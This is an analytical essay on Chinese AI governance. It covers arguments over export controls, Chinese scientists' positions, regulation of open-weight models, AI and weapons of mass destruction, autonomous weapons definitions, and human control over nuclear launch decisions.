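Chinese officials imply that containment is dangerous as well as unfair, and the *Global Times* has claimed that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The argument is roughly that AI risks cross borders, so every country needs the technology and skills to prepare for them. On this view, export controls and closed groupings keep these from outsiders, who then develop AI under no shared rules, which makes everyone less safe.

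Suppose an AI agent on rented servers attacks a power company in Zambia. The danger crosses borders, since the attacker could be anywhere and the agent could attack a German company next. But developers in only a few countries can build the most capable models, so controlling what leaves their laboratories may protect Zambia better than anything Zambia can do for itself.

Zambia would still need defences, and on this point the official argument is strong. TC260 notes that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The company's defenders would want a model about as good as the attacker's. An American critic might reply that they can rent one online without owning chips or weights, but the provider could refuse the request or withdraw the service. Hugging Face ran into this kind of problem after the July intrusion and turned to a Chinese open model. The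 case for sharing is weaker in biology, because a clinic can treat patients without a model that helps design pathogens.

It is less clear that export controls keep Zambia unprepared. The obstacles Guterres described come largely from a lack of investment, and lifting the American controls on China would not give Zambia a data centre. Beijing can point to one broader American rule. According to Cheung and Wang, Washington announced a worldwide licensing requirement for the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, but withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

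China itself has a serious shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Chip controls don't explain all of that gap, but they surely make it harder to close.

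The best evidence that exclusion can backfire is how Chinese companies adapted. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open-weight models partly to make up for scarce chips, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models for free. If they are right, American controls have encouraged the kind of release that is hardest to supervise. Defenders of the controls can reply that a chip shortage doesn't stop anyone from testing a model before releasing it, and that if Liang is right about the two-year gap, the controls have also delayed the most dangerous Chinese models.

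There are few binding shared rules to exclude anyone from. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents while the chip controls were still in force, though *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. So restrictions on hardware sour relations, but they haven't made cooperation on safety impossible.

The argument that wider access makes the world safer is sound for testing methods, incident warnings and defensive tools, which do more good when more countries have them. It fails for the most dangerous capabilities, and the Commerce Ministry implicitly admits this in its October draft by proposing to ban exports of automated malware.

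### What Chinese scientists say at home

Chinese scientists may share the official views on development even though the statements they sign abroad rarely mention those views. A joint statement contains only what all its signatories will accept. Some Western signatories would have refused to condemn chip controls, and the Chinese signatories could hardly have endorsed them, so the obvious compromise was to leave them out.

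Zeng Yi's work in China suggests that he shares some of the government's views on development and containment. His World Internet Conference report criticised export controls, and he had also spent years promoting AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It would be unfair to treat this as a show for officials, since a scientist can fear that AI could cause human extinction and also want it to provide better weather forecasts for farmers in Kenya.

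Xue Lan has described geopolitical rivalry as one of the main obstacles to governing AI, which is close to the official Chinese complaint, though he does not blame any single country. The 2024 report he drafted on safety research as a public good connects safety and development better than most official texts do, because under its proposals poor countries would receive help with safety itself. In July 2026 he and Yoshua Bengio spoke at a Shanghai forum whose topics, according to Concordia AI, included open weights.

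The contrast is sharper for Zhipu's Tang Jie, who signed the Venice statement and the appeal for red lines. Speaking in China in January 2026, he focused on competition, warning that the gap between Chinese and American large models, in both performance and computing power, may not have narrowed at all, according to Cheung and Wang. Wanting his company to catch up doesn't necessarily conflict with wanting limits on AI, because limits on every developer would also help it catch up.

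Gao Wen's remark in December that development is paramount matches the official position most clearly, but Gao is not one of the IDAIS scientists. There is little evidence of the IDAIS scientists' views, and it is hard to interpret because experts in China have good reasons not to contradict the leadership in public but can criticize American export controls without risk.

In Beijing and again in Venice, Chinese scientists signed statements that went against the official position by proposing that countries could lose access to global markets if they failed to meet common safety standards. This would exclude countries because of their conduct, whereas the Chinese government complains that the United States excludes China simply for being China. A Chinese official could accept that distinction in principle but would want to know who decides whether a country has met the standards.

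### Open-weight models

The two agendas conflict over open-weight models. When a company publishes a model's weights, a start-up in Lagos can run, study and adapt the model without permission from Washington or Beijing, but so can a criminal group. The scientists asked for oversight of open copies, while the Chinese state has encouraged companies to release more of them. In Shanghai, Xi called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

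Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before that speech. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-source model. The company uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials evidently did not consider the open release of K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk.

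Beijing also has self-interested reasons to support open models. When weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a leading model directly. They need the help, since by Liang's account it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers have focused on models that use computing power efficiently and are easy for customers to adapt, which suits countries with few chips of their own.

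The companies have their own motives and don't all agree on openness. Li Zixuan of Zhipu told an interviewer that openness makes a company famous and that Americans wouldn't accept a closed Chinese service. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld at least one of its best models. Schaefer expects commercial pressure to keep models closed to increase, because larger models cost more to train and closed models are easier to make money from.

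Open models have a worrying safety record. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open models, finds no commonly adopted safety standards and large differences between developers. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in TC260's 2025 framework about the abuse of open models.

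In the 2026 framework, TC260 identifies safety problems with both open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, while one company alone designs a closed model's safeguards, under rules that outsiders can't easily check and users can't adjust. Both criticisms are fair, but the first is more serious because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, whereas a regulator can order a company to open its closed model to auditors.

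An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. Most people, the engineer argued, lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This may be right about threats from states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who need to run only a few copies and can rent or steal the servers.

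Registering every copy of a model, as the scientists want, would be difficult in practice. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. An official who spent ten minutes on each would need more than nine years of full-time work, and the list would be out of date by then. Governments could realistically register the original model and perhaps its most capable or popular descendants. The London signatories made a more practical request, which was to test models before their weights are released and delay the release where necessary.

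Chinese legal scholars have worked on the same problem. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would mostly stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. This ban is very close to a red line and is stricter than the London proposal, which allows release after a delay.

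| | Oxford and London statements | Chen Bing's proposal | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Dangerous capability | Importance to strategy and national security | A list of technologies, including models above 2 trillion parameters |
| Before an open release | Registration, tests and possibly a delay | Filing, an assessment or no open release, depending on the tier | An automatic licence for restricted technology |
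| Copies already public | Registration and a way to shut them down | Not specified | Exempt |

The draft is the only one of the three backed by a government. It would give the state a formal say over open releases for the first time, mostly based on model size. The size limit would cover Kimi K3 if it weren't already public, but not DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Size is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a smaller model trained on the right material can be better at hacking than a larger one. The draft's separate item on finding security flaws might cover such a model.

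Concern about hacking by non-state groups appears in both the draft and the London statement, but only their timing connects them, so they count as parallel. Registering every open copy is still not official policy.

ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in late October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. In a Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

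If Moonshot finished a 3-trillion-parameter successor to K3 under the final rules, it would apply for a licence and probably get it almost immediately. Under the London proposals, testers would first measure how well the model hacks. If it was dangerously good at hacking, its release would be delayed while defenders fixed the flaws it had found. The Commerce Ministry could ask for the same tests, since it would already be reviewing the licence application. For now, its notice requires exporters to register their identity, the recipient and destination country, the technology's purpose, and the value of the deal. This information doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download can't know who the recipients will be.

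## Weapons and military AI

China's draft export controls would stop companies from selling automated malware abroad, but they wouldn't restrict how China's own armed forces use AI. People debating weapons and AI often confuse three separate problems. Someone might use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. A weapon might choose and attack its targets without a person's approval. A government might use AI in nuclear command, the system of sensors, communication links and people it uses to decide on and order a nuclear strike.

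A rule for one of these problems does little about the others. AI companies can prevent a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas, for example, but that wouldn't restrict drones that hunt soldiers, and the companies can't stop a president from trusting a computerised missile warning.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 set five red lines for AI. One of them, reprinted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, concerns weapons of mass destruction. It rules out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design them, or that would breach the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. All five regular Chinese signatories backed this red line.

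Testers could measure a "substantial" increase by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose 50 chemistry graduates work from textbooks and the internet, and another 50 also have the model. If five people in the first group produce a workable design, six in the second would mean the model added little, and 25 would mean it added a great deal. The signatories didn't say where between six and 25 the increase would become substantial.

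The word "actors" includes governments, so the clause, read literally, would forbid AI that helps a nuclear-armed state's own laboratory design a better warhead. The signatories were probably thinking of terrorists and rogue states, but they didn't limit the clause to them. Chinese officials usually specify terrorists, extremists or other non-state groups, as TC260 did in its 2025 framework and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu did at the Security Council. Their wording leaves states free to use AI in weapons programmes that treaties allow.

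The highest-ranking official text on the subject is the arms control white paper that the State Council Information Office released on 27 November 2025. Concordia AI reports that the white paper calls the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Dual-use chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also go into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. The white paper also mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

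Concordia AI thinks the white paper was the first central government policy document to highlight the link between AI and such chemicals. But its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to China's role in the workshop. This is plausible, since other Chinese government bodies have raised AI's biological and nuclear risks. The white paper doesn't propose to ban models that help people make chemical weapons.

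Foreign specialists disagree about how much these risks worry Beijing. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast from May 2026, Matt Sheehan suggests, in what he calls a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials have been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists building weapons with AI because they don't feel besieged by foreign terrorist groups. They think of terrorism as mainly domestic, he says, and their fear of foreigners centres on the United States.

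Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, called this a bad take. He argued that the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. He thinks officials worry less about AI and these weapons because they assume AI adds little to what attackers can already do, and that assumption may be changing. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism in public, so the lack of public debate is poor evidence of what officials think.

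If Gewirtz is right, scientists could change officials' minds with test results. Better tests would matter less if Sheehan is right, because officials would still doubt that anyone wanted to attack China this way. The available evidence fits both views. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of its long safety report of November 2025. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

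Experts outside government have gone further on biology. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held an unofficial dialogue with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, in Beijing in November 2025. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* calls for shared standards for overseeing dual-use research in the life sciences. It also says that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. This is a red line in the strict sense, although it restricts biologists rather than AI.

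Xiao Xi of Jilin University wants stronger checks on biological weapons and warns that people can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, then use it to reconstruct dangerous organisms. Concordia AI sees possible common ground with Washington on such checks, because President Trump and a senior State Department official both supported using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

Chinese officials and scientists share a concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction. The scientists also propose banning models that would substantially help someone develop these weapons, but the ban is not official policy.

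### What scientists have said about autonomous weapons

None of the Beijing red lines covers weapons that choose their own targets. Years before, in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions.

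In August 2017 more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies, including James Chow of the Chinese robot maker UBTech, sent a second letter to the UN, warning of a "third revolution in warfare". It is unconfirmed whether any of the five regular Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements signed either letter.

In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, Zeng Yi argued that human control over AI-enabled weapons must be sufficient, effective and responsible, and that operators must not be overloaded. This is stricter than asking only that operators be able to stop a weapon. An officer supervising 300 drones may be able to stop any of them but have no time to judge which one is about to make a mistake.

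Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Xue signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. Its organisers gave examples of possible red lines without endorsing them, including bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control and on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Chinese diplomats have worked on autonomous weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a paper for the treaty's expert group in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. That month, Chinese diplomats also said they would support a short protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they didn't propose to ban developing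 or producing them.

In a second paper, in 2022, China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It called other autonomous weapons "acceptable" and said states should regulate them. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

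Many governments support a similar two-tier approach, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes that support as growing. This approach would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war and put limits on all the others. *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes parallels between its own approach and China's. The two are alike mainly in dividing autonomous weapons into two classes. The Red Cross would ban any that target people directly, along with unpredictable ones such as those controlled by machine learning, while China's banned class is much smaller.

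### A drone that people can recall

Suppose an officer sends an armed quadcopter over a square kilometre of farmland, programmed to attack anyone carrying a rifle. For 40 minutes, the drone searches, selects targets and fires without human approval. An operator watches on a screen and can call it back at any time. The manufacturer finalized its software before the flight, so it doesn't learn while operating.

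| Characteristic | Meaning in China's papers | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries a charge large enough to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, since it looks for rifles |
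| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

The drone clearly has only one of the five characteristics, so it doesn't meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon. It could still shoot a farmer carrying a spade. Mistaking a spade for a rifle is an error in recognising targets, whereas China's fourth characteristic describes a weapon that doesn't distinguish between targets at all.

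The ban the researchers wanted in 2015 would outlaw the same drone, which is almost exactly the example they gave. The Red Cross would also prohibit it because it targets people directly. China's papers would put it in the acceptable class as long as its user complied with the laws of war. An army could therefore buy thousands of these drones and give one operator the recall buttons for all of them.

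Jamming makes the quadcopter harder to classify. Armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a piloted one. If this quadcopter loses its link and keeps searching for targets, nobody can recall it, and it has the first three characteristics for the rest of the flight. But it still looks for rifles and doesn't learn, so it doesn't meet China's definition of unacceptable. It isn't acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The papers don't seem to say what should happen to a weapon that fits neither class.

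The scope of the ban depends on how many of the five characteristics a weapon must have. One can't be enough, because lethality is on the list and would by itself cover every rifle. If a weapon must have all five, the ban covers only a machine that nobody can stop, that kills indiscriminately and that changes in ways its owner can't predict. Few generals would want such a weapon, since it would endanger their own troops as much as the enemy, so banning it would restrict China's armed forces very little.

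A middle reading would prohibit lethal weapons that have any one of the other four characteristics. It would ban the jammed quadcopter but not the one with a working link. Chinese diplomats could adopt this reading without contradicting their papers, which list the characteristics but don't specify how to combine them. It would make a nearly empty ban useful, but would still allow people to build drones that choose whom to kill.

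A reasonable argument for a narrow definition is that governments may be able to agree quickly to ban a few extreme weapons, and could then limit where, when and against whom soldiers use common ones. These limits matter more under China's definition than under the others, because nearly every real weapon would be regulated rather than banned.

### The 2021 paper and the military AI summits

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI in general, including uses other than weapons, such as planning and intelligence, to the CCW's review conference. China asked countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for human control over weapon systems and precautions against the spread of military AI.

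The paper's request that countries not seek absolute advantage was clearly meant for Washington, but it would apply equally to Beijing if China took the lead. The paper included no way to verify compliance. It required weapons to stay under human control but didn't specify whether a person must approve each attack or only be able to stop it.

China has endorsed some international declarations on military AI but not others. The main series of meetings on the subject is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a rather general call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 60 countries signed a "blueprint for action" that China didn't endorse (Yang, 2024, *US Among 60 Countries to Sign AI Military Use Blueprint*). The blueprint included more specific points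 on AI-enabled drones, risk assessment, human control and preventing the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction.

China and the United States declined to join the declaration on responsible military AI at the most recent summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

| Summit | Outcome | China | United States |
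|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | Declined | Joined |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Declaration | Declined | Declined |

The subjects of the Seoul blueprint don't explain China's refusal very well, because Chinese papers also call for human control and precautions against proliferation. The level of detail may explain it better, since China joined the vaguest of the three texts. The choice of forum may have mattered too. The summits take place outside the UN, and Geopolitechs quotes a Chinese position that countries should support the UN and build governance frameworks on "broad consensus". But China's own World AI Cooperation Organization is also outside the UN, so Beijing doesn't object to every such forum.

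That position repeats much of the 2021 paper. It calls on all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep weapons under human control at all times. It also recommends managing military AI in tiers, much as TC260 grades civilian AI. In the 2025 white paper, the government added a call for quality control and ways to respond to risks, and promised to avoid an AI arms race. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, again urged governments to be cautious about military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

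### UN votes and the Geneva decision

China abstained when the UN General Assembly first adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Resolutions on the subject have passed easily every year since. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the November 2024 committee vote as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions.

On 29 October 2026, the committee passed a more ambitious text asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. China didn't, but whether it voted in favour or abstained is unconfirmed.

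In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China considers the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) the best forum for addressing autonomous weapons and supports negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". This condition lets Beijing favour a treaty in principle while it decides when talks should begin. The CCW works by consensus, so China could also block any rule there.

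Prospects for a treaty seemed to be improving in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Earlier drafts from the expert group had described a weapon that can select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, which would include the recallable quadcopter. But governments would still have to decide which of the weapons they had defined to prohibit.

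The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish a year earlier.

The talks ran into Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty weakened their text step by step to win support from Russia and the United States. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" that might be only partly binding. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to states negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they had been removed by half past three.

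Member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively.

China wasn't one of the main obstacles, by these accounts. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on a report in *The Guardian*, lists China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This is weak evidence of commitment, because the same list includes European and NATO states in general, yet Britain, France and Germany also appear among the countries that resisted a binding law.

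Beijing also didn't have to reveal what limits it would accept, since Russia was blocking progress. China's position will become clearer if the talks reach the question of which weapons to prohibit. If it insists on limiting the ban to weapons with its five characteristics, it could accept a binding treaty and keep nearly every autonomous weapon it might want to build. Accepting a ban on weapons that target people directly would bring it much closer to what AI researchers asked for in 2015.

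For now, Zeng and Chinese diplomats both call in general terms for human control over weapons, but no official Chinese text includes the ban proposed in the older letters on drones that choose which people to kill.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

The clearest commitment that Chinese officials and scientists share concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, which is close to the wording of China's 2021 paper.

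Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes the outcome in almost the same terms and calls it an important public consensus on military AI, so both sides appear to understand the sentence the same way. The sentence also applies in all circumstances, as a red line should.

The understanding is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed countries. It contains no definitions, inspections or penalties. An outsider would find it very difficult to tell whether a government had broken it, because nuclear command systems are among the things states keep most secret.

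The two governments' commitment to human control covers only the "decision". Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and tells a president, with 98 percent confidence, that missiles will land in ten minutes. It recommends a response, and the president gives the order. Both governments have kept their commitment because a human made the decision. But the president had no time to check the data, so if the system was wrong, human control did not prevent the mistake.

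Human judgement has mattered at that earlier stage. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a fault and reported a false alarm to his superiors. He had no authority over the decision to launch. If software had done his job and passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have had full control of that decision, but much worse information to base it on.

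The United States, Britain and France had already adopted broader wording in a joint 2022 paper, promising to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of Petrov's work. The 2024 understanding has no equivalent, and if American negotiators proposed the 2022 wording to Beijing, they did not secure most of it.

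Under China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, its leaders would decide whether to use them only after an attack, or after a warning of one if they chose to respond that early. A country that waits for the explosion has little need for fast computers, but one that plans to launch on a warning depends heavily on the systems that produce it.

### How the understanding came about

Only a few months earlier, China had refused to promise to leave nuclear decisions to humans. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House disclosed the refusal in 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology director at the US National Security Council, said that summer that all countries should sign up to the principle. China had told the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided a direct statement on nuclear launches.

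Gewirtz, who worked on these talks, recalls in ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" on AI safety because Chinese officials disliked discussing it while Washington was tightening export controls. He says they later realised that the world expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers and that talking had little downside. He leaves open "whether we wore them down or won them over". Meanwhile, officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024.

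Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had also held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019, so Chinese and American experts had five years to discuss military AI before the presidents met. Fu, who had worked in the foreign service, could have explained to Chinese diplomats why the commitment was safe to make.

But nothing public shows that these conversations changed the Chinese position. The American government had adopted the principle and was pressing China to do the same, which is enough to explain where the idea came from. The five Beijing red lines don't mention nuclear command. The nuclear commitment therefore counts as parallel by the tests used here, although the unofficial dialogue may have made it easier for Beijing to accept.

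Mexico and other countries later proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on keeping human control and oversight in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. A committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The United States and other nuclear-armed states voted against it. China's vote is unconfirmed. About a year earlier, the United States had asked every country to accept much the same principle, so nuclear powers seem to prefer making this promise on their own terms.

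### Sun Chenghao's proposals

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao Qian at Fu's Tsinghua centre, published ideas for building on the understanding just before the May 2026 summit. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Sun would extend the understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the UN. He would also deepen it with more detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risks in operation.

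The horizontal part should be easy for Britain and France, which already made a stronger promise in 2022. Russia is the important addition, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Its behaviour in Geneva in November doesn't suggest it will readily accept new limits on military AI, though a one-sentence political statement would require much less of it than a treaty on drones.

The vertical part could fix the weakness in the word "decision". Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for its use there. For instance, they might allow AI to sort satellite images but require two independent kinds of sensor and a trained officer to confirm an attack before any warning reaches a president. They could also forbid AI from recommending a launch. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed red lines for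 AI in nuclear command as a subject for the dialogue.

Such rules would still be hard to verify, but each government would have its own reasons to follow them. Neither wants to start a nuclear war because of a software error, and a state gains little by secretly removing the officer who might catch such an error. This makes the rules easier to trust than a limit on training new models, where cheating could bring a real advantage. But if either side feared that an attack could destroy its missiles within minutes, it might be tempted to remove the officer so that it could respond faster.

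The two governments haven't publicly taken up Sun's proposals. Before the May summit, they considered discussing autonomous weapons that behave uncontrollably, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fudan University, but their September announcements covered AI risks and incidents without mentioning weapons. In November, Scott Bessent reported from Shenzhen an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would cover much more than nuclear weapons. Without an agreed text, however, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that an officer launched the quadcopter 40 minutes earlier.
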